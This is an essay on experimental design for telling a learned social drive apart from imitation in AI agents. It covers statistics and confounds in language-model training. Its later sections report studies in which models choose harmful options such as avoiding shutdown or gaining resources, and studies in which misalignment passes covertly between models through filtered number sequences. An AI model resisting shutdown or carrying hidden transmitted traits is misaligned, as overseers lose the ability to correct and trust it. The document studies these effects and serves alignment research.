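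When the experts are removed, the learner loses their approval as well as their example. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates with himself whether kindness that grew out of a desire for approval needs occasional contact with others who might catch one misbehaving. His pessimistic side observes that people go off the rails when isolated or given unchecked power. His optimistic side replies that designers might find the mechanism behind this need and adjust it. To test for this need, an experimenter could have an admired agent visit from time to time to watch and react, without ever handling food. If sharing lasts with these visits and fades without them, the learner needs contact with the agent but doesn't need to see sharing demonstrated.

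### Unfamiliar needs and new recipients

Situations that no demonstrator faced can also help separate a drive from copying. Suppose the demonstrators only fed hungry neighbors, and the test partner is thirsty. A learner that copied passing food should offer food or do nothing, while one whose drive responds to any discomfort has a reason to bring water. It also has to know how to do so, so every learner should first practice finding and carrying water alone. If the learners keep learning during the test, the experimenter can compare how soon those with and without the drive begin to help.

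A working drive can fail this probe if it responds only to hunger, as Yoshida and Man's does. Experimenters therefore have to specify in advance which needs the drive covers. Passing doesn't prove that a learner has the drive, because a sophisticated imitator might have learned from the experts to give others whatever they lack. Testing learners trained the same way but with the drive turned off would show whether imitation alone can produce this behavior.

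Results with new recipients are harder to interpret. A learner that copied "pass food to whoever is at the hatch" will feed any newcomer, while a drive may respond only to familiar kinds of partner. Byrnes thinks human social drives rely on innate cues, such as faces and voices, that reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria. People differ on cases in between, such as whether a fly's feelings matter. Comparing gifts to hungry and well-fed newcomers is therefore better than counting gifts to newcomers in general. The test could also include a box that shows the signal for hunger but never eats. A learner that keeps feeding the box is responding to the signal, much as a person might worry about a teddy bear.

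### Raising the cost of helping

Animal researchers often measure motivation by how hard an animal will work. They might require 2 responses for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and record the *break point*, the point at which the animal gives up. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to helping among artificial agents.

Mao and colleagues' world has a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat both red and yellow fruit, but it can't tell the colors apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. A helping event occurs when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it. To make the tall agent sacrifice more when it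 helps, they put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. The tall agent can't eat anything while crossing it.

The tall agent's reward includes a penalty for getting ahead of its partner:

r′(tall) = r(tall) − β × max(R(tall) − R(short), 0)

Here r is the reward from eating, and R is the sum of an agent's rewards so far, with older ones counting for less. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in worlds with deserts of up to 15 units. They then froze the networks and tested deserts of 0 to 20 units, including sizes the agents had never encountered. Their memory still let the agents adapt to each new desert. As the desert grew, the agent with the strongest drive consistently helped more than the middle one, and the one with the weakest drive stopped helping.

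The order fits the strength of the drives, but Mao and colleagues caution that they cannot yet draw conclusions about the agents' moral cognition. An inflexible agent might keep doing anything it had learned, whatever the cost, so they want evidence that cost deters an agent from morally neutral actions but not from helping. They did not run this comparison, and they doubted that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent.

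The experiment also had no demonstrators and no agent with β at zero, which limits how well it can separate a drive from copying. Each tall agent trained with its own short partner, which may have learned how much help to expect. A short agent that had given up trying to pick fruit could not start a helping event, so the partners might explain part of the difference. Testing every tall agent with the same scripted partner would remove this problem. The experimenter should also record how much the tall agent eats, since the agent can reduce its penalty by eating less as well as by helping.

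A sharing experiment can use a copied custom, such as a detour, as the neutral comparison. The experts demonstrate both the detour and food delivery over short distances, and the test then lengthens both. If learners with the drive abandon the detour when it reaches 4 steps but still deliver food from 12 steps away, general inflexibility can't explain the deliveries. Learners raised the same way but without the drive should abandon both at about the same point if the two take equal effort.

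A precise specification also lets the experimenter predict the break point. With Yoshida and Man's reward function, feeding a hungry partner is worth about 1.47 units when the partner's discomfort counts at half weight. If each step of carrying food subtracts 0.1 units from the reward and we ignore the discount on later rewards, a well-fed learner should deliver from up to 14 steps away. At quarter weight, the limit should be 7 steps. If learners raised with different weights have break points that match these predictions, plain copying is a poor explanation, because the experts demonstrated the same deliveries to all of them.

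## Analyzing the results, with a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an experimenter has raised learners in all six cells of the grid, in a world where a learner that passes food loses a meal and gets nothing in return. The table gives the average rate at which learners in each cell passed food to a needy partner.

| | No demonstrators | Generous experts | Selfish experts |
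|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Drive off | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Among learners that grew up with kind experts, those with a social drive reached a rate of 0.85 and those without it reached 0.55, so the drive raised the rate there by only 0.30. Most studies would report only the 0.85, which makes the drive look more effective than it was.

### Effects and interactions

Without demonstrators, the drive raises sharing from 0.05 to 0.60, an effect of 0.55. Without the drive, generous demonstrators raise it from 0.05 to 0.55, a copying effect of 0.50. Either the drive or copying can therefore produce substantial sharing on its own.

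An *interaction* is the amount by which one cause changes the effect of another. Generous experts add 0.25 when the drive is on and 0.50 when it is off, so the interaction is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. The drive's effect also falls by 0.25, from 0.55 without demonstrators to 0.30 with generous experts.

Among selfish experts, the drive's effect is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, so the fraction of the effect that remains despite their example is 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. Subtracting the drive-off rates first is important. If drive-off learners had shared at a rate of 0.30 in both conditions for some unrelated reason, the drive's effect would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.15, and only half of it would have remained. Dividing 0.45 by 0.60 would still have given 0.75.

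Statistical software usually also reports a *main effect*, one factor's effect averaged over the levels of the other. For the drive, this is (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.40)/3, or about 0.42. That average describes none of the three rearing conditions, so it is a poor summary when the effects differ this much.

### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Whether two causes seem to strengthen or weaken each other can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) illustrate this with simulated data from a company that offers its staff mentoring. Mentoring cut resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among people working on site, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among people working remotely. The reduction was larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff relative to their resignation rate without mentoring (76% against 30%).

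The sharing data have a similar problem, called a *ceiling effect*, because a rate can't exceed 1. If generous experts added 0.50 for learners with the drive, as they do for drive-off learners, the rate would be 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Even perfect sharing would therefore have given an interaction of −0.10.

Log-odds have no ceiling. For a rate p, they are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The effects of generous experts on this scale are:

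drive on: ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 1.33

drive off: ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.05/0.95) = 3.15

The interaction is still negative, at 1.33 − 3.15 = −1.82. With no interaction on this scale, learners with both the drive and generous experts would have shared at a rate of 0.97. They shared at a rate of only 0.85, and the ceiling alone doesn't explain the difference.

The simplest reading of these data is that the drive and the experts' example mostly work separately rather than interfere with each other, and that the second cause often adds nothing because the first has already prompted the learner to share. Suppose that each can independently prompt a learner to pass food. The drive cuts the rate of failing to share from 0.95 to 0.40, and generous experts cut it from 0.95 to 0.45. Together, two independent causes would leave a failure rate of 0.95 × (0.40/0.95) × (0.45/0.95) = 0.19, and so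 a sharing rate of 0.81. The sharing rate in the table is slightly higher. Applied to failures, the ratio formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives (0.15 × 0.95)/(0.40 × 0.45) = 0.79. A value of 1 would mean no interaction, so the two causes together prevent slightly more failures than we would expect if they were independent.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one scale. Saying that drive and rearing "interacted" is therefore informative only if the researcher names the scale. The same problem arises in genetics. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 statistically significant interactions between people's genetic scores and their sex, and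 46% of them lost significance when the scale changed. To illustrate, a gene variant that made everyone 1% taller would add more centimeters to men, who are taller on average.

An interaction is more robust if it reverses the direction of an effect. For example, if a drive increased sharing among generous experts and reduced it among selfish ones, it would do so on every scale that preserves the order of the rates. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that such a rescaling can remove an interaction only if the lines on its graph do not cross.

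The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the data. Plain rates are best for measuring how often the partner gets fed, and failure rates for testing whether two causes work separately. It also helps to make the test hard enough that no group shares nearly all the time, for example by placing the partner farther away.

There is also a floor effect. Drive-off learners' sharing rate was 0.05, which left little room for it to fall, so the lack of change doesn't show that they ignored the selfish experts.

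### Why there is no "percent innate"

The percentage of the sharing that counts as innate depends on the order in which we add the two causes, and we can't tell from the data which order is correct. Sharing rises by 0.80 between the cell with neither cause and the cell with both. If we add the drive first and the generous experts second, the drive contributes 0.55 of this rise, or 69%. If we add the experts first, the drive contributes 0.30, or 38%.

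Dividing up the variation among learners doesn't help. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the geneticist Richard Lewontin's argument that any such division depends on which genotypes and environments a population contains. The invented data show how large this dependence can be, even when the drive's code stays the same. Suppose half of the learners have the drive, and half of each type grow up without demonstrators. If the others grow up among selfish experts, the drive accounts for 95% of the variation between the cell averages. If they grow up among generous experts, it accounts for 54%. If every learner has the drive, it accounts for none.

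According to *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, Lewontin also held that we cannot truly partition variation in a trait among causes in genetics and development. We can still say what a particular change would do. For example, removing the drive from learners raised among generous experts lowers their sharing from 0.85 to 0.55.

### What counts as one subject

A result from a single random start, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "an anecdote", doesn't show what a drive does to learners in general, because a learner trained from another random start might behave differently. Testing one learner 10,000 times would give a very precise sharing rate, but only for that learner.

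Biologists make the same mistake with animals. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than females. Weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each gives ten measurements but almost no information about whether the sexes differ. Lazic and colleagues also surveyed 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Only 22% clearly used the right unit, which in those studies was the parent or litter.

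For something to count as one unit, the experimenter must assign it to a condition and treat it independently of the others, and the units must not influence one another. Learners that grow up together fail the last requirement, and a social drive makes such influence even more likely. Lazic and colleagues compare such units to students who copy one another's answers in a test, which makes their scores more alike and the average look more precise than it is. Emotions can spread between subjects in the same way, so *Refinement of tickling protocols to improve positive animal welfare in laboratory rats* allowed in its analysis for the possibility that rats in one cage might respond to each other's moods.

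Suppose an experimenter trains 30 learners, six in each of five worlds. If the sharing rates of learners in the same world correlate at 0.8, the 30 learners provide about as much information as six independent ones. The simplest solution is to average the sharing rates in each world and enter that average as one training run. Repeated tests of one learner should also be averaged.

### How many runs

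How much the results vary between training runs determines how many runs the experimenter needs. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and there are n runs per cell, the average for a cell has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction combines four of these averages, so its standard error is

√(4σ²/n) = 2σ/√n

With σ = 0.15 and 5 runs per cell, the standard error is 0.134, so the interaction of −0.25 is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just below the usual threshold of about 2. With 20 runs per cell, the standard error is 0.067 and the interaction is 3.7 standard errors from zero. An experimenter with 5 runs per cell would miss a true interaction of this size more than half the time, and would need about 12 runs per cell for an 80% chance of detecting it.

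The drive's effect without demonstrators is easier to establish because it is larger and estimating it requires only two cells. With 5 runs in each, it is 5.8 standard errors from zero. The survival share is less certain. With 5 runs per cell, its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 1.14, so the drive may have lost most of its effect or none of it. With 20 runs per cell, the interval narrows to 0.52 to 0.94.

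Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that in its setting 16 runs per condition would support a claimed gain of 5 percentage points, but a gain of 2 points would take about a hundred. If σ is 0.15, detecting even a 5-point difference between two cells takes about 140 runs in each.

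These calculations assume that the experimenter knows σ, but an estimate from a few runs can be far too low. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) warns that averaging over 3 or 5 runs is usually risky. One algorithm it describes did very badly in about 5% of runs. Ten runs would contain no such failure about 60% of the time, so the algorithm would look better and more consistent than it was. About 30 runs gave an accurate average. Similarly, a drive that occasionally produced a hoarder could look perfectly reliable in a small sample. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, includes two tasks where the confidence interval was narrower with 3 runs than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

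Matching the runs can reduce how many are needed. The experimenter gives one learner in each cell the same initial network and sequence of world layouts, then calculates the effects within each matched set. If sharing rates within a set correlate at 0.5, five sets put the interaction 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.9. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that the gain depends on a positive correlation, which a pilot experiment can check. Patterson and colleagues also suggest separate random-number generators for the agent and its world. With a shared generator, an agent that uses more random numbers than its match will end up in a different world.

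Comparing yes-or-no verdicts takes more runs than comparing success rates. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared agents with and without memory on a simple search task. Detecting a 10-point difference in success rates took 11 matched pairs of runs. Detecting the same difference in the proportion of runs that had "acquired" the task took 93, because the verdict depended heavily on chance in the tests. Retesting the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Labels such as "intact" and "lost" have the same weakness, so the experimenter should analyze the underlying rates and use the labels only to describe the results.

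### Showing that rearing made no difference

Now suppose learners with another drive share at a rate of 0.60 without demonstrators and 0.59 among selfish experts. A nonsignificant difference between these rates doesn't show that selfish experts had no effect, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a large effect.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an *equivalence test*. The experimenter first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, for example 0.10, then tests separately whether the data rule out a true difference above 0.10 and whether they rule out one below −0.10. If the data rule out both, the experimenter can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

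With σ = 0.15 and 5 runs per cell, the interval for the difference of 0.01 is −0.17 to 0.19, so the result is inconclusive. With 20 runs per cell, it is −0.07 to 0.09, which supports the claim. Passing the test with 20 runs takes some luck, though, because even if the true difference were zero, the experimenter would need about 40 runs per cell for an 80% chance of passing.

Researchers also need to justify the margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what the smallest difference is that would still support the theory. In the main example, a loss of 0.10 would be about a fifth of the drive's effect without demonstrators. A researcher who claims that a drive resists bad examples would have to explain why a loss of that size is unimportant.

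A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Reveron-Fonseca had decided in advance that agents with memory would have to beat agents of similar size without memory by at least 15 points. When the agents without memory could see how much time had passed, the gap was only 3.3 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.0. Most of the apparent benefit of memory had therefore come from knowing the time. The remaining gap was probably real, but it was much too small to support the original claim.

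### Many behaviors and many comparisons

An experimenter might score five behaviors, such as sharing, warning and comforting, on four measures each, which makes 20 comparisons. If neither drive nor rearing affected any of the measures, and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one result with p below 0.05.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need p below 0.0025. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If sharing, warning and comforting had p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, only sharing would be significant under Bonferroni, but all three would be under Holm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a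 study of language-model training, applies Holm's correction separately within groups of related tests.

The experimenter has to account for the correction for multiple comparisons when choosing the number of runs. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared ways of governing simulated agents, using five runs of each. On several measures, every run under one system scored higher than every run under another. With five runs per group, this complete separation gives a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest the chosen test can produce. Multiplying by the 15 comparisons gives 0.12, so no result could have passed the correction. With six runs per group, the same separation would have given a corrected p-value of 0.03.

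### Reporting every cell

A report should give the average, the number of training runs and a confidence interval for each of the six cells, even those that seem uninteresting, so that readers can calculate the effects on another scale.

The results of individual runs belong in the report too. An average of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15 could come from 20 learners clustered around 0.60, or from ten that share at 0.45 and ten that share at 0.75. The second pattern would suggest that the drive can develop in two ways.

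Patterson and colleagues advise against replacing a run that breaks down with one from a new random start, because the method under test may have caused the breakdown. They also repeated a well-known comparison of two learning algorithms, and their 30 runs varied more than the 5 in the original publication. When they deliberately kept only the best 5 runs for each algorithm, their results looked much more like the published ones.

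## When the learner has already been trained on human text

The rearing conditions in the grid assume that the experimenter knows whom the learner has met. That assumption fails for agents built on language models, which many social simulations now use. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. People wrote most of that text, and it includes novels, advice columns and news stories in which people share food or refuse to. A model placed in an empty world with one hungry partner has therefore already been exposed to human demonstrators through its training text.

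The effect of training on human text shows up before any rearing begins. *The Memory Curse (2026)* reports that six models cooperated 87% to 100% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when they saw no earlier rounds and did not reason before choosing. They had no companions to copy. If learners with the social drive turned off share that readily from the first step, a ceiling effect may hide the drive's effect.

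These rates can't serve as a human baseline either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either never cooperated or cooperated far more than the 20% to 50% reported for people in prisoner's dilemma studies. A simple learner trained only on its own rewards cooperated in 42% of rounds.

Using a network that has never been trained on text avoids the problem of prior imitation. If the experiment needs language, the experimenter can change the model's training text or compare the model with other versions of itself, but with either method the training text still contains behavior from many human demonstrators.

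| Method | What it varies | What remains in the learner's past |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the text | Whether the learner has read about a chosen kind of conduct | Related conduct, and whatever the filter missed |
| Add text | The number of selfish or cooperative examples | All the ordinary text |
| Compare a base model with later versions | Training after pretraining | All the pretraining text |
| Restrict the text by date or source | Which people wrote the examples | The customs of those people |

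### Filtering text and adding examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four language models trained on different material about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on text from which a filter had removed documents that discussed AI or hostile nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the total, and repeats of other documents filled the gap. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faced a dilemma and chose badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

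The test had 4,174 questions, each with a harmful option that would, for example, help an AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions but not in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
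| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last three rows resemble rearing a learner without demonstrators, among selfish experts, and among generous experts, respectively. Good examples had a large effect that extended to new situations, while bad examples had a small effect that did not. The Boston children showed the opposite pattern, following stingy parents but not generous ones. Bad examples may have had little effect on the model because ordinary text already contains so many badly behaved AIs. The good examples often included more than the right choice, describing an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it. The filtered model had read little about such dilemmas.

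Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and each took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time. Their error bars come from eight ways of presenting the questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The difference between 45% and 51% could easily be due to the random start. The fall to 9% is harder to explain that way, especially since models that read the good examples only near the end of training also improved.

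The filtering is a narrow deprivation experiment because it removed stories about AI but left stories about people. Removing every example of human sharing would take out far more text, including much of what a model needs to understand hunger, food and other people. A model that then failed to share might not understand the situation.

All four models then went through the same *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still made the harmful choice in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now made the harmful choice less often than the ordinary one. So the effect of bad examples may reverse after further training.

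OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a less successful attempt with a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents scored about equally, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, all three had indistinguishable average scores.

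This result is evidence against using answers to multiple-choice questions to measure conduct. But OpenAI tried only one collection of documents and added it only after pretraining, so reading about good behavior might still affect action under other conditions. A sharing experiment should make the learner actually hand over food, in situations unlike those in the added text.

### Comparing a base model with its later versions

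Developers often release a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, along with versions trained further. Comparing them takes little effort, but it isolates only the effect of the later training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for seven families of models. Each family had a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games.

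In the game closest to food sharing, a player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. When players could see up to 40 past rounds, base models gave 53% to 54% of the time, depending on the payoffs. Fine-tuned versions gave 13% to 16% of the time, and final versions 9% to 12%. The base models may have been choosing almost at random, rather than showing a generosity learned from human text that later training undid. Random choice would produce a rate near one half, and their giving hardly changed when the total benefit to others fell from 2.4 times what the giver gave up to 1.1 times. But their choices weren't random in every game. In another, base models volunteered 81% of the time when volunteering reduced their payoff a little and 70% when it reduced it a lot.

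Each version played only with copies of itself, so the models' partners also changed from one version to the next. Letting players see 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 for fine-tuned versions and 11 for final versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that players may react to one another's defections and fail to return to cooperation. Giving every version the same scripted partner would separate the learner's own tendency to cooperate from this feedback.

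A single decision also cannot replace repeated play. In a public-goods game, final versions contributed about 9 percentage points more often than fine-tuned ones in a single decision, but about 1 point less often over repeated rounds.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained versions usually did better. The study measured how well the models predicted people, not how the models themselves behaved. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes models toward behavior that people approve of, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that people actually engage in. If so, post-training is a second round of learning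 social behavior from examples, and these examples are more carefully chosen.

### Text from another time

An experimenter can also choose demonstrators by when they lived. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931 and a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text. Ranke-4B, one of the models surveyed in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), comes in versions with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946.

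Training a model only on text from before 1931 is closer to cross-fostering than to deprivation, because people already shared food then and wrote about it. Talkie even learned to converse partly from etiquette manuals, which contain direct instructions on how to treat others. If a model trained on old text and its modern twin shared with different kinds of people, the difference could reflect the customs of their periods or the quality of the text. Levine and colleagues found that models learn only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones, so the two models need to pass the same tests of basic competence before their sharing is compared.

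Later text also leaked in. Talkie knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents had wrong dates or modern introductions. Modern influence also entered during post-training, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's answers. After this process, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those on websites. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter and limited the answers their 7-billion-parameter model learned from to the vocabulary of historical documents. This keeps out modern words, but a demonstrator's influence may not depend on recognizable words.

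### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then trained a "student", initially a copy of the same model, on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

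This matters for cross-fostering because an experimenter may use one language model to demonstrate for another. Suppose a friendly chat model plays a selfish expert, the learner trains on the transcripts, and a filter confirms that nobody in them shares. If the learner shares anyway, the experimenter may attribute the sharing to its innate drive, but the learner could have picked up the chat model's friendliness from details of how the transcripts were written.

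Gisler and colleagues tested a similar conflict between content and source. Their teacher model preferred dolphins but paraphrased sentences that insulted them. A second model checked the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded the unfaithful ones. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults. When the sentences were unrelated to animals, the difference was 19.1 points. For eagles, the differences were 12.8 points with insults and 11.1 with unrelated sentences. The insults therefore did little or nothing to keep students from picking up the preference. The effects for three other animals, tested only with unrelated sentences, were much weaker or not statistically significant. Nobody has shown that students can pick up generosity from a generous teacher's selfish transcripts in this way, but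 checking the transcripts' content would not rule it out.

Attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed success. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in the model Qwen. In one case, students named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers, versus 0.06% for students of a neutral teacher. But students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect.

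Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, make the strongest case against a general effect. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to train a model. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices whose width r is called the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. Nief and colleagues found that transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transmission also depended on the prompt. At one rank, students named wolves in 50% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as their training and in 13% when it had no instruction, compared with 9% before training.

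An experimenter who trains all of a learner's weights therefore has less reason to worry. But LoRA is common, so its artifacts could still spoil an experiment. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine the method behind OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Cloud and colleagues used for some of their main results. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), another team also found the effect only with low-rank training but regarded this as part of the mechanism. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also trained chains of students, each on the output of the one before. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones, so replacing the demonstrators with their own pupils would not quickly remove it.

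The safest demonstrator is a simple script, which has no hidden preferences to pass on. If the demonstrators must be language models, they should come from a different family than the learner, since the evidence for transmission between families is mixed. Sham fostering also helps. Some learners train on selfish transcripts by a friendly model, and others on transcripts of the same events by a neutral copy of that model. The experimenter can also give the demonstrators a preference for owls, which works like an invisible arbitrary custom, and check whether the learner acquires it. If it does, other traits may have passed too, but a negative result is weaker evidence because some traits pass more easily than others.

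*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a more direct remedy. It traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, and removing that direction from the teacher's data prevented the transfer. But the experimenter has to know which trait to look for.

### Would a reward function override the text?

These findings may not apply to a learner whose drives are part of its reward function and keep acting throughout its life. Training on text doesn't change a fixed reward function. If Byrnes is right that people unlearn desires their rewards don't support, the learner should also lose habits from text that its rewards don't support.

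Some language models lose the cooperation they brought from earlier training once selfish play earns more reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models from several families on their own payoffs in social dilemmas. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models all began with higher average rewards than greedy players would earn, then drifted toward greedy play. OpenAI's experiment points the same way, since further reinforcement learning affected behavior in conversations and agent tasks more than the added documents did.

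However, a reward can only strengthen behavior that the learner tries, and a model trained on text about sharing may be more likely to try it. The text could then have a lasting effect by determining which behaviors the reward can reinforce. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of early text can persist through some post-training, although their post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks.

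Reward can also pass on a demonstrator's traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred a particular animal scored them. The judge began as a copy of the student, and the student received only the judge's scores. By Kim and Choi's main statistical criterion, the student's preferences shifted toward the judge's animal in 17 of the 48 combinations of model, animals and method they tested. A typical shift was small, changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's answers barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

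If a language model computes the social drive, for example by rating how distressed a partner looks, the learner may also pick up other things from the ratings. Removing the model along with the drive would then remove both influences. A fixed formula such as Yoshida and Man's avoids this. Otherwise, the same model could rate something irrelevant, such as the tidiness of the room, for learners without the drive.

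The language-model findings are good evidence about what can contaminate an experiment, but much weaker evidence about how long earlier training will affect a learner with permanent drives. To test the second question, an experimenter could train copies of one base model on extra text about either generous or selfish agents, then train half of each group with a social drive and half without. If the reward function eventually overrides the text, the two groups with the drive should end up sharing equally often, and the two without it should stop sharing when it doesn't increase their reward. If the text has a lasting effect, the groups trained on text about generous agents should keep sharing more.

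Such an experiment does not need to repeat pretraining. Tice and colleagues got much of the benefit of their good examples by adding about 1 billion tokens of training at the end, half of them from the artificial documents. After post-training, those models made the harmful choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had read such documents throughout. An experimenter could therefore do many training runs from one base model, though the results might not hold for a different base model.
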